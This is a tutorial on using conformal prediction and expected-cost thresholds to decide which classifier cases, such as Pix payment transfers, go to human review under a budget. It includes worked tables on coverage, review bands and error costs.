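# Using conformal prediction to decide which cases go to human review, at the lowest expected cost and within a review budget

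## The decision to automate or defer, and what conformal prediction guarantees

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case. A classifier with a reject option can also defer, which means sending the case to a human reviewer instead of deciding automatically. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that offers one way to decide when to defer. It gives each case a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often those sets contain the true label. If the set holds exactly one label, the system can act on it. If it holds two labels or none, that is a reason to defer.

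Payment fraud is a typical use. Transfers on Pix, the instant-payment network of Brazil's central bank, settle within seconds and the paying bank cannot take them back, so it has to decide before the money moves. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates the network and lets the bank clear each outgoing transfer, block it, or hold it for an analyst. Blocking an honest transfer harms the customer. A hold lasts up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which a transfer that nobody has examined goes through.

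In the central bank's data, about one in 18,000 transfers (0.0056%) ends in a fraud claim that the banks accept. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank report that fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 (EBA, 2025).

### What a review costs, and how many there can be

A fraud that the bank clears is a missed positive ("positive" means the class one is looking for), and an honest transfer that it blocks is a false alarm. These errors rarely cost the same. The mean accepted fraud on Pix was R$1,975, and in 2025 the official recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value in accepted claims, so an average missed fraud costs around R$1,800. For a wrongly blocked transfer, Zeimarani and colleagues assume a cost of R$50 plus 2% of the amount, or about R$90 on a transfer of that size. On those figures, a missed positive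 costs about twenty times as much as a false alarm, though the R$50 is their guess and no public source supports it.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses C_FN for the cost of a missed positive (a false negative), C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_rev for the cost of one human review (the review cost), all in the same units. The expected decision cost is the average cost per case, counting missed positives, false alarms, reviews and the reviewers' own errors.

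The review budget is the largest number or share of cases that the reviewers can take, whatever each review costs. If the bank had only the cost to consider, it could decide each transfer on its own. A review that costs R$5 and would save R$8 in expectation is worth doing, however busy the day. But if the team can examine only 100 transfers a day, the decision also depends on the other transfers, and the R$8 transfer gets a review only when fewer than 100 others would save more.

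Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, distinguish two problems. In the first, each abstention has a fixed cost, and the classifier decides each case by comparing that cost with the probability of error. In the second, the classifier may abstain on up to a fixed fraction of cases without penalty. In both, the best rule is to abstain where the classifier is least sure, but under a cap the cut-off depends on the whole population of cases and has to be estimated from data. They recommend the second problem when nobody can put a precise cost on an abstention and the bottleneck is how fast people can work through the deferred cases. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) lists a third option alongside these, which is to fix a target error and automate as many cases as that target permits.

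Fraud teams usually have to consider both the cost of errors and a limited review budget. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested their deferral method with unequal error costs and nine synthetic analysts, each with a workload limit. Timing can limit reviews as much as headcount does. In one PixSim comparison, 52% of alerts expired unexamined under a fixed rule. Matching the analysts' shifts to the hours when transfers arrive cut that to 2% with no extra staff time.

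### Where the two ideas came from

The theory of the reject option goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Accounts differ slightly on what each paper contributed. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the model with an explicit rejection cost to the 1970 paper. Shekhar and colleagues credit the 1957 paper with the optimal rules for both that model and the one with a capped rejection rate, and the 1970 paper with the relation between error rate and rejection rate. Chow's rule defers a case when the highest class probability falls below a threshold, and it is optimal if the probabilities are correct.

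Conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the model, so it does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it makes only minimal assumptions about the data. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer in the late 1990s.

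### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained classifier that outputs probabilities, and a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled cases that played no part in the training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that comes down to three steps:

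1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. This is the case's score. It is high when the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Choose a miscoverage level α, the limit on how often a set may leave out the true label. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the half-brackets mean rounding up.
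3. For a new case, work out 1 minus the probability of every possible label, and keep each label whose score does not exceed the threshold. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

Here are ten invented calibration cases, sorted by score.

| Rank | True label | Classifier's probability of fraud | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | honest | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | honest | 0.03 | 0.03 |
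| 4 | honest | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | honest | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 6 | honest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | honest | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 8 | honest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | fraud | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | fraud | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With α = 0.20, k = ⌈11 × 0.80⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.40. A new transfer with a fraud probability of 0.05 scores 0.05 for "honest" and 0.95 for "fraud". Only the first score is within the threshold, so the prediction set is {honest}. At a fraud probability of 0.70, the set is {fraud}. At 0.45, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, both above the threshold, so the set is empty. A stricter α of 0.10 raises k to 10 and the threshold to 0.75, so the transfers at 0.45 and 0.70 both get {honest, fraud}.

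The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n old ones. If the new case is like the ten old ones, its score for its true label is equally likely to fall in any of eleven places among their scores. The prediction set includes the true label when that place is one of the first nine, which has probability 9/11, about 82%. Using the eighth score as the cutoff, because it is the 80% mark of ten cases, would lower the probability to 8/11, about 73%, below the 80% target.

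The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that the new case is equally likely to take each place among the calibration cases. Independent draws from an unchanging population satisfy it, as do some weaker arrangements. The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's quality. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores yield valid sets, though these would be large and useless.

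Fraud data violate exchangeability in at least two ways. First, new scams appear after the calibration set is closed. Second, screening affects which frauds the bank can identify. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it, and Zeimarani and colleagues make the same point about blocked transfers. A bank that calibrates on its past cleared transfers is therefore using only the frauds that got past the old rule, which differ from the frauds the new rule will be applied to.

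### What marginal coverage promises, and how it fails the rare class

When exchangeability holds, conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the true label is in the set for at least 1 − α of all cases. If no two scores tie, average coverage also exceeds that target by at most 1/(n + 1). Both guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, but a bank has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage for a single calibration set. At α = 0.10 and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. For the ten-case example at α = 0.20, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so ten cases are too few for calibration.

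Coverage is also averaged across classes, so it can be high overall but low for one class. In the table, the threshold of 0.40 produces sets that contain the true label for nine of the ten transfers, including all eight honest ones but only one of the two frauds. The other fraud, at 0.25, gets the set {honest}, and a system acting on that set would clear it.

Marginal coverage is an average of the per-class coverages weighted by how common each class is, so the common classes dominate it (*Predicted Class Correction*, 2026). If one case in 18,000 is fraud, prediction sets that never contained the label "fraud" would still cover the true label 99.994% of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a general lower bound in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. If a share π of cases is positive, a marginal guarantee at level α ensures coverage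 of at least 1 − α/π among the positives, and it gives no guarantee for them when π is smaller than α. With 22.8% positives and α = 0.10, the lower bound is only 56%.

The misses tend to fall on the rare class, though they need not. A classifier usually gives rare positives modest probabilities, so their scores are often among the highest, which the threshold cuts off. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the effect on datasets of chemical compounds with a 90% coverage target. On one dataset, where 23% of the compounds belong to the smaller class, overall coverage was 90.2%, but it was 98.1% within the larger class and 64.8% within the smaller one. The gap widened with imbalance. Coverage of the smaller class was 89.4% on a dataset where it made up 46% of the compounds, 38.9% where it made up 16%, and 4.2% where it made up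 8%.

This is a preprint by two authors, and the last figure is based on about 28 rare compounds per test split. However, the pattern doesn't depend on their data, because it is mostly arithmetic. If overall coverage is at the target, the smaller class must fall short by the larger class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of the class sizes. A surplus of 8.1 points times a ratio of 3.26 predicts a shortfall of 26 points, and the measured shortfall was 25. The same pattern appears in medical images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage was above the target for the common harmless mole and below it for melanoma, while the overall guarantee held.

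### A separate threshold for each class

Class-conditional (Mondrian) conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "fraud" is the ⌈(n₁ + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the n₁ calibration frauds, and the threshold for "honest" is computed in the same way from the honest transfers. Since the class of a new case is unknown, each candidate label is tested against its own threshold. The prediction sets then include the true label for at least 1 − α of the frauds and at least 1 − α of the honest transfers.

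Where the smaller class made up 23% of the compounds, this raised its coverage from 64.8% to 90.3% and lowered the larger class's coverage to 89.6%. The average prediction set grew from 1.05 labels to 1.26. With two classes, this means that at least 26% of compounds had both labels and so needed review, compared with at least 5% before.

The ten-case table has two frauds, which is too few for the method. At α = 0.20, the formula sets the threshold at the third smallest fraud score, but there are only two scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so every prediction set includes "fraud" and the system cannot clear any case. Li and colleagues show that this happens whenever a class has ⌈1/α⌉ − 2 or fewer calibration cases, so the method needs at least four frauds at α = 0.20 and at least nine at α = 0.10.

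Suppose the bank finds two more confirmed frauds, to which the classifier had given fraud probabilities of 0.50 and 0.12. The bank doesn't need to add honest transfers in proportion, because the guarantee requires exchangeability only within each class (*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, 2026). The fraud scores are now 0.40, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88. The threshold is the fourth smallest, 0.88, so the prediction set includes "fraud" when the fraud probability is at least 0.12. For the eight honest transfers, the threshold is the largest score, 0.30. Transfers with a fraud probability below 0.12 therefore get {honest}, those from 0.12 to 0.30 get both labels, and those above 0.30 get {fraud}.

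A transfer at 0.35 falls in that last range and gets {fraud}, although the classifier gives it a higher probability of being honest. This is consistent with the method, which controls how often each true label is included in the prediction set. The thresholds don't account for the cost of a wrong block.

Nine frauds are also a bare minimum. With nine frauds and α = 0.10, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and by the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates, about 13% of such calibration sets would give a threshold that covers less than 80% of frauds. Finding nine frauds takes about 160,000 labelled Pix transfers, and finding 1,000, enough to keep coverage within about two points of 90%, takes 18 million. Pix handles 5.9 billion transfers a month and could in principle supply them, but a hospital looking for a rare disease could not find that many patients. Li and colleagues calculate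 that even when 22.8% of patients are positive, it takes 55 labelled patients to have a 90% chance of including at least nine positives.

### Calibrated probabilities are something else

A calibration set is data, whereas calibration of probabilities is a property of a classifier's output, meaning that about 20% of the cases it scores 0.20 turn out to be positive. Conformal sets are valid even when the probabilities are badly calibrated, but good calibration does not protect the rare class. The classifiers that Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov checked had average calibration errors of only 0.04 to 0.10, and marginal coverage still collapsed on the smaller class. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier never gives any transfer a fraud probability above 0.30. If a label enters the set only when one minus its probability is within a single threshold, no set will ever contain "fraud"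 under any threshold below 0.70.

Recalibrating the probabilities may not change the conformal sets. Li and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing correction preserves the order of the scores within each class, and class-conditional thresholds depend only on that order. A single pooled threshold mixes the two classes' scores, so the same correction can move the boundary and change which cases the system clears. Li and colleagues also fit the correction and set the thresholds on different labelled cases, because labels already used to adjust the probabilities no longer provide an independent test of them.

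Comparing expected costs requires calibrated probabilities. Whether a R$5 review is worthwhile for a transfer with a predicted fraud probability of 0.02 depends on whether two in a hundred such transfers are frauds, and a coverage guarantee does not establish that.

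## Set the costs and find which cases are worth a review

With calibrated probabilities, the system can calculate the expected cost of each decision and choose the lowest. If p is the probability that a case is positive, clearing the case has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed positive. Flagging the case, which means treating it as positive, has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. For example, if a missed positive costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, then at p = 0.20 clearing costs 2.0 on average and flagging costs 0.8.

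Without reviewers, the system should flag a case when flagging has the lower expected cost, which is when p exceeds C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this cut-off. With C_FN = 10 and C_FP = 1, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the system flags the case at p = 0.20 even though it is probably negative. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

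### The review band

A reviewer who never errs replaces the expected cost of an automatic decision with a fixed cost, C_rev. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule: find the automatic decision with the lowest expected cost, and defer if even that one costs more than deferring. With two labels, a review is therefore worthwhile only if it is cheaper than both clearing and flagging:

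- Review is cheaper than clearing when p > C_rev / C_FN.
- Review is cheaper than flagging when p < 1 − C_rev / C_FP.

The range between these limits is the review band. If a review costs 0.5, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.50. The system clears cases below the band and flags cases above it. The 0.09 cut-off lies inside the band, so it matters only if there are too few reviewers to review every case in it.

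Elkan points out that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number changes no decision. Without review, only the ratio of the two error costs matters. With review, two ratios matter, C_rev / C_FN for the lower edge and C_rev / C_FP for the upper edge. You can therefore set the costs by deciding how many reviews a missed positive is worth and how many a false alarm is worth, without expressing any of them in money.

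The system also doesn't need an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rule that acts on probabilities above 0.8, which leads to the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. In the example here, the probabilities need to be accurate around 0.05 and 0.50, and an error elsewhere matters only if it moves a case across one of those thresholds.

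### Chow's rule is the equal-cost case

If both errors cost the same amount C, the band runs from c to 1 − c, where c = C_rev / C. A case is inside that band exactly when its highest class probability is below 1 − c, so one confidence threshold is enough. This is Chow's rule for two classes. Chow (1957) posed the more general problem of minimising expected risk, given a weight assigned to each consequence in advance.

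When the two kinds of error have different costs, the review band is not centered on p = 0.5. Suppose a missed positive costs 10, a false positive costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. A case at p = 0.06 is then worth reviewing, even though the classifier is 94% confident that it is negative, while a case at p = 0.90 is not, even though the classifier is only 90% confident that it is positive. A single confidence threshold cannot send only the first case to review, because the classifier is more confident about that case than about the second.

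*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) finds the same asymmetry in a system that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. The paper sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. A review is then worthwhile if the probability of error exceeds 1% when the model predicts a safe day, or 33% when it predicts a warm day.

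Separate thresholds for each class can help even when the costs are equal. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, they give a better trade-off between errors and rejections than Chow's rule when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

### The worked batch

The following 1,000 cases are in five groups with calibrated probabilities. The costs are again 10 for a missed positive, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. The expected saving from a review is the expected cost of the cheaper automatic decision minus the cost of the review.

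| Group | Cases | p | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cheaper decision | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | clear | −0.40 |
| B | 200 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.94 | clear | 0.10 |
| C | 100 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | flag | 0.30 |
| D | 50 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.60 | flag | 0.10 |
| E | 50 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | flag | −0.40 |

Without review, the best rule clears A and B and flags the rest. Groups A to E cost 60, 120, 80, 30 and 5, a total of 295, or 0.295 per case. With unlimited review, the system sends B, C and D to review. Those 350 reviews cost 175, and the automatic decisions on A and E still cost 65, so the total is 240. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would cost 500, more than reviewing none.

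The reviews save 55, but lowering the cut-off saves 290. A classifier that flags only cases above 0.50 would clear C and D, and the batch would cost 585. Lowering the cut-off to 0.09 reduces that cost to 295 without any reviews.

This is why the expected saving has to be measured against the best automatic decision, not the system's current one. If the system currently clears group D, reviewing one of those cases appears to save 3.5, but flagging it automatically would save 3.4 without a review.

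### The most a review can save

The cost of the cheaper automatic decision rises with p until the cut-off, then falls. At the cut-off, clearing and flagging both cost C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP), which is the ceiling on the review cost. If a review costs more than this, the lower edge of the band passes the upper edge and the system should defer nothing. With error costs of 10 and 1, the ceiling is 10/11, or about 0.91.

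The ceiling is always below the smaller of the two error costs. If both errors cost the same, it is half that cost. With C_FP = 1, increasing the cost of a missed positive from 10 to 1,000 only raises the ceiling from 0.91 to 0.999, because the system can always flag a case, which never costs more than C_FP. A higher miss cost makes more low-probability cases worth reviewing, but a review that costs more than a false alarm is never worthwhile.

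A result in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues appears to contradict this. When a false alarm costs 1, the break-even review cost rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed positive rises from 5 to 50. With calibrated probabilities, the break-even review cost can be at most 0.83 and 0.98 at those two costs, so 4.35 is more than four times the limit.

This is probably because Singh and colleagues calculate the break-even point against a classifier that uses the cost-based cut-off. If the classifier's probabilities are too low for many positives, it clears them, and the calculation counts catching them as a benefit of review. Flagging every deferred case automatically would cost at most 1 per case, so it is a better choice than a review at 4.35.

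### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer gets a fraction e of cases wrong, whatever the true label. A review then costs C_rev plus e × (p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_FP), because a reviewer's mistake does the same damage as the system's. Both Yu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues charge for review in this way. The band now has these edges:

- The lower edge is (C_rev + e × C_FP) / ((1 − e) × C_FN + e × C_FP).
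- The upper edge is 1 − (C_rev + e × C_FN) / ((1 − e) × C_FP + e × C_FN).

At e = 0.05, the band shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to about 0.058–0.31. The upper edge moves much further than the lower one because review can introduce a costlier mistake there. Without review, the system would flag a case at p = 0.40, and the worst outcome would be a false alarm costing 1. A reviewer might clear the case when it is a true positive, which costs 10.

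The ceiling also falls. At the cut-off, p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP both equal the old ceiling, so a reviewer's mistakes cost 2e times that amount on average. The new ceiling is therefore the old one multiplied by (1 − 2e), which gives 0.82 in the example. With an error rate of 22.5%, the ceiling drops to 0.5, and a review that costs 0.5 is not worthwhile for any case.

In the worked batch, a 5% reviewer error rate cuts the saving per review to 0.023 for group B and 0.16 for group C, and turns it into a loss of 0.13 for group D. The best rule now defers only B and C. The batch then costs about 274, and reviews save 21 in total instead of 55. If a team assumed perfect reviewers and still deferred D, the batch would cost about 281.

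Reviewers may also miss positives more often than they raise false alarms, in which case the formula needs a separate error rate for each label. Those rates have to be measured, which a later section covers.

### Where the cost figures come from

Each error cost in the formulas is the extra cost of getting a case wrong rather than right. A faulty truck part needs replacing whether or not the system spots it, so C_FN includes the cost of a breakdown on the road but not the price of the part.

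**Credit.** A cost table published with a set of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to approving a borrower who defaults, 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan argues that this table is economically incoherent. A refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same value.

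He tests it with four customers, one for each combination of decision and outcome. The bank earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. Four good loans would earn it 4. The true difference is 8, but the table gives 6.

The mistake doesn't affect the cut-off, though. If a refusal is worth 0, a default costs 5 and a good loan earns 1, the bank should refuse when p exceeds 1/6, and the published table gives the same cut-off. But the mistake would mislead a bank that compared total costs between two months with different shares of good borrowers.

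Deferral can look worthless if its expected cost leaves out the benefit of a correct decision after review. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tried seven sets of costs on diabetes test results from 768 women, and in four of them deferral never lowered the expected cost. One of those four assigned a benefit of 400 to detecting diabetes and 200 to a correct all-clear, and a cost of 50 to a missed case, 25 to a false alarm and 12.5 to deferral. The paper describes the 12.5 as the cost of a new classification by another system, but it doesn't count the benefit of 400 or 200 that a correct new classification could bring.

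If the second classification is correct and its benefit counts, C_FN is 450, C_FP is 225 and the ceiling is 150. Deferral at 12.5 is then easily worthwhile, as it is in all seven sets of costs. He also chose the figures himself. He writes that a missed diagnosis costs much more than a false alarm, yet he made it only twice as costly in every set.

**Fraud.** Here the costs differ from one transaction to the next. In Elkan's example, approving a fraud of x dollars loses x and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x. Refusing a fraud is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance. That makes C_FN equal to x + 20 and C_FP equal to 20 + 0.02x. If a review costs $5, the thresholds depend on the amount:

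| Payment | Cut-off without review | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 34% | 12.5% to 75% |
| $100 | 15% | 4.2% to 77% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% | 0.5% to 88% |

A payment with a 2% chance of fraud is worth reviewing at $1,000 but not at $100. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) builds a rule of this kind. It divides the classifier's outputs into regions and finds a transaction value for each region below which the system decides automatically.

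With the Pix costs from the previous section (about R$1,800 for a missed fraud and R$90 for a wrong block) and a review at R$5, the band starts at a fraud probability of 0.28%. That is 50 times the share of transfers that end in an accepted fraud claim, so reviewing an average transfer would cost far more than it saves.

**Maintenance.** *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), a dataset from the truck maker Scania, contains sensor data from heavy trucks, some of which had a fault in the air pressure system. A false alarm costs 10, for an unnecessary check by a workshop mechanic, and a missed faulty truck costs 500, because it may break down. Without review, the cut-off is therefore a fault probability of about 2%.

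Scania released the data for a contest that ranked entries by these costs. The winning entry had 542 false alarms and 9 missed trucks among 16,000 test cases, for a total cost of 9,920. The runner-up had 52 fewer false alarms but missed three more trucks, for a total of 10,900.

These figures can't exceed 9.8, slightly less than the 10 that a mechanic's check costs. It is therefore never worth sending uncertain trucks to a mechanic for review, because flagging a truck already does that. A review only makes sense here if it costs less than a workshop visit, for example if an engineer looks at the sensor readings remotely.

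These costs can vary widely within one company. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) gives estimates from Scania's experts for another engine part. A false alarm costs 7 to 10, depending on how urgent the alarm is, and a missed failure costs 200 to 500, rising as the failure gets closer. A missed failure could therefore cost 20 to 71 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off between 1.4% and 4.8%.

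A two-class rule has to reduce that table to one decision. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* classifies each truck as healthy or at risk, then chooses the threshold with the lowest cost under the full table.

### Testing a range of costs

Cost figures are often guesses, but *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues) argues that choosing the most accurate model instead still means choosing a cost. When a model can defer, ranking models by accuracy implicitly sets the relative cost of errors to zero, which the paper calls probably one of the worst choices available.

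A better approach is to work out the rule for several plausible costs and see where the decisions change. Yu and colleagues call their 100:3:1 ratio illustrative and vary the cost of a missed positive from 1 to 500. In the worked batch, with the false alarm at 1 and the review at 0.5, the results are:

| Cost of a missed positive | Groups deferred | Reviews | Cost without review | Cost with review |
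|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C, D | 150 | 205 | 170 |
| 10 | B, C, D | 350 | 295 | 240 |
| 20 | B, C, D | 350 | 423 | 300 |
| 100 | A, B, C, D | 950 | 897 | 480 |

The same 350 cases are worth reviewing if a missed positive costs anywhere between about 8.3 and 50, so the team doesn't have to settle whether it costs 15 or 40. The exact cost matters near 8.3, where group B becomes worth reviewing, and near 50, where the 600 cases of group A do. If the true cost is 5 and the team sets its rule for 10, it reviews group B at a loss, and the batch costs 210 instead of the 205 it would cost with no reviews.

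The cost of a false alarm needs at least as much attention, because it limits how much a review can be worth. In the example, halving it to 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.48, just under the price of a review, so no case is worth reviewing. If a wrongly blocked Pix transfer cost R$10 instead of the assumed R$90, the limit would be R$9.94. Reviews at R$5 could still be worthwhile, but the cut-off for blocking without review would fall from 4.8% to 0.6%.

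When the costs are unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes setting a maximum rejection rate for each class, then looking for the two thresholds that best separate the classes within those limits. Pietraszek observes in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* that people often set the parameters of abstaining classifiers ad hoc.

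Any pair of thresholds implies a set of costs, if the probabilities are calibrated and the reviewers are accurate. A team that sends cases to review when their probability of being positive is between 0.02 and 0.70 is acting as if a missed positive costs as much as 50 reviews and a false alarm as much as about 3.3. Managers who can't estimate the cost of a missed positive may still be able to judge whether avoiding one is worth 50 reviews.

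## Turn prediction sets into actions, and choose the miscoverage levels

The conformal abstention rule acts automatically when the prediction set holds exactly one label and defers otherwise. With 0 for negative and 1 for positive, it works like this:

| Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|
| {0} | clear the case |
| {1} | act on it as a positive |
| {0, 1} | defer |
| empty | defer |

Hallberg Szabadváry et al. and Singh et al. both use this rule. It saves work on the {1} cases only if acting on them needs no human. A bank can block a transfer automatically, but in the lung-cancer triage that Li et al. studied, {1} is an urgent flag that a clinician has to follow up. Li et al. therefore count flags as reviews, and only {0} predictions save time.

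### Why a set comes out empty

A set with both labels means the classifier can't rule out either at the chosen α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection. They call an empty set novelty rejection, the term for rejecting cases unlike the training data. Singh and colleagues also treat an empty set as a sign of atypical or out-of-distribution features.

With the score from the three-step procedure (1 minus the probability of the label), that reading is usually wrong. If p is the probability that a case is positive, the label 0 has a score of p and the label 1 has a score of 1 − p. The two scores add up to 1, so both can be above their thresholds only when p is in the middle. An empty set, like a set with both labels, therefore marks a case with an uncertain prediction. The transfer with a fraud probability of 0.45 got an empty set at α = 0.20 and both labels at α = 0.10.

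An unusual transfer can easily get a single label. If the classifier gives a new kind of scam a fraud probability of 0.001, the prediction set is {honest} and the system clears the transfer.

Empty sets can also mean that the classifier is accurate. Coverage can't be much higher than 1 − α, so when α is 0.20, the sets from a classifier that is right 98% of the time have to leave out the true label far more often than the classifier errs, which happens when sets are empty. On a breast-cancer dataset in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), almost 19% of the sets were empty and none had both labels, while very few of the single labels were wrong. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) concludes that if α is 0.20 and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the other predictions are probably correct.

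An empty set is better evidence that a case is unusual if the score measures the case's similarity to each class separately, because the case can then be unlike both classes. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) proposes such a method, BCOPS, which aims to predict only for cases similar to the training data. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) also interprets its empty sets as suggesting outliers, because those cases have low similarity to every known class.

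Similarity scores can give both labels to too many cases, though. The 2019 paper gives an example with two classes that differ clearly in one of ten measurements. Sets based only on how common a case is within each class gave both labels to a large share of the data, because the nine uninformative measurements obscured the useful one. BCOPS addresses this by training a classifier to separate the classes. A team that uses 1 minus the probability as its score needs a separate check to catch unfamiliar cases.

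### With two classes, the rule is a pair of thresholds

Let q0 and q1 be the conformal thresholds for labels 0 and 1. The prediction set includes 0 when p is at most q0 and includes 1 when p is at least 1 − q1. The system therefore defers cases where p lies between q0 and 1 − q1 and decides the rest.

Which of the two numbers is larger determines the kind of deferral. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, distinguishes these situations:

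- If q0 + q1 is above 1, some sets can hold both labels and none can be empty.
- If q0 + q1 is below 1, some sets can be empty and none can hold both labels.
- If q0 + q1 is exactly 1, the two cut-offs coincide and the system defers nothing, apart from ties.

Two-label sets and empty sets can lead to the same actions. With q0 = 0.30 and q1 = 0.95, cases between 0.05 and 0.30 get both labels. With q0 = 0.05 and q1 = 0.70, the same cases get empty sets. Both pairs clear, flag and defer the same cases, but coverage is much lower with the second pair. Zwart points out that this swap never changes the actions as long as the system treats both kinds of deferral alike.

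Marginal conformal prediction uses one threshold, q, for both labels. If q is above 0.5, the system defers a case when its highest class probability is at most q. If q is below 0.5, it defers when the highest class probability is below 1 − q. Either way, this is Chow's rule with a confidence threshold of max(q, 1 − q). *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) also notes this. In the ten-transfer example, q was 0.40 at α = 0.20, so the system deferred cases below 60% confidence. At α = 0.10, q was 0.75, so it deferred cases at or below 75% confidence.

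So for two classes, thresholds on p can produce any deferral that conformal prediction makes. Conformal prediction sets those thresholds to meet a coverage target, while the cost rule sets them from the costs of review and errors, at C_rev / C_FN and 1 − C_rev / C_FP.

### The worked batch under different values of α

The worked batch has 103 positives and 897 negatives. Suppose the calibration set has the same composition, and the system uses class-conditional thresholds. At α = 0.10, the threshold for positives is the ⌈104 × 0.90⌉ = 94th smallest score among the 103. The 85 smallest are in groups E, D and C, so the 94th is in group B, and q1 is 0.94. The threshold for negatives is the 809th smallest score among the 897, which is in group C, so q0 is 0.20.

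The prediction set therefore includes label 1 when p is at least 0.06 and label 0 when p is at most 0.20. Group A gets {0}, groups B and C get {0, 1}, and groups D and E get {1}, so the system defers the 300 cases in B and C. The reviews cost 150 and the automatic decisions on A, D and E cost 60, 30 and 5, for a total of 245. That is 50 less than the best rule without review and 5 more than the minimum of 240.

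Here are the results for other values of α, with the same α in both classes:

| α | 0 enters the set up to p = | 1 enters the set from p = | Groups deferred | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | A, B, C (both labels) | 900 | 485 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | B, C (both labels) | 300 | 245 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | B (both labels) | 200 | 275 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | none | 0 | 295 |
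| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | B, C (empty) | 300 | 245 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.90 | B, C, D (empty) | 350 | 240 |

Raising α loosens the guarantee and shrinks the prediction sets. The number of reviews falls to zero as two-label sets become single labels, then rises again as single labels become empty sets, which also go to review.

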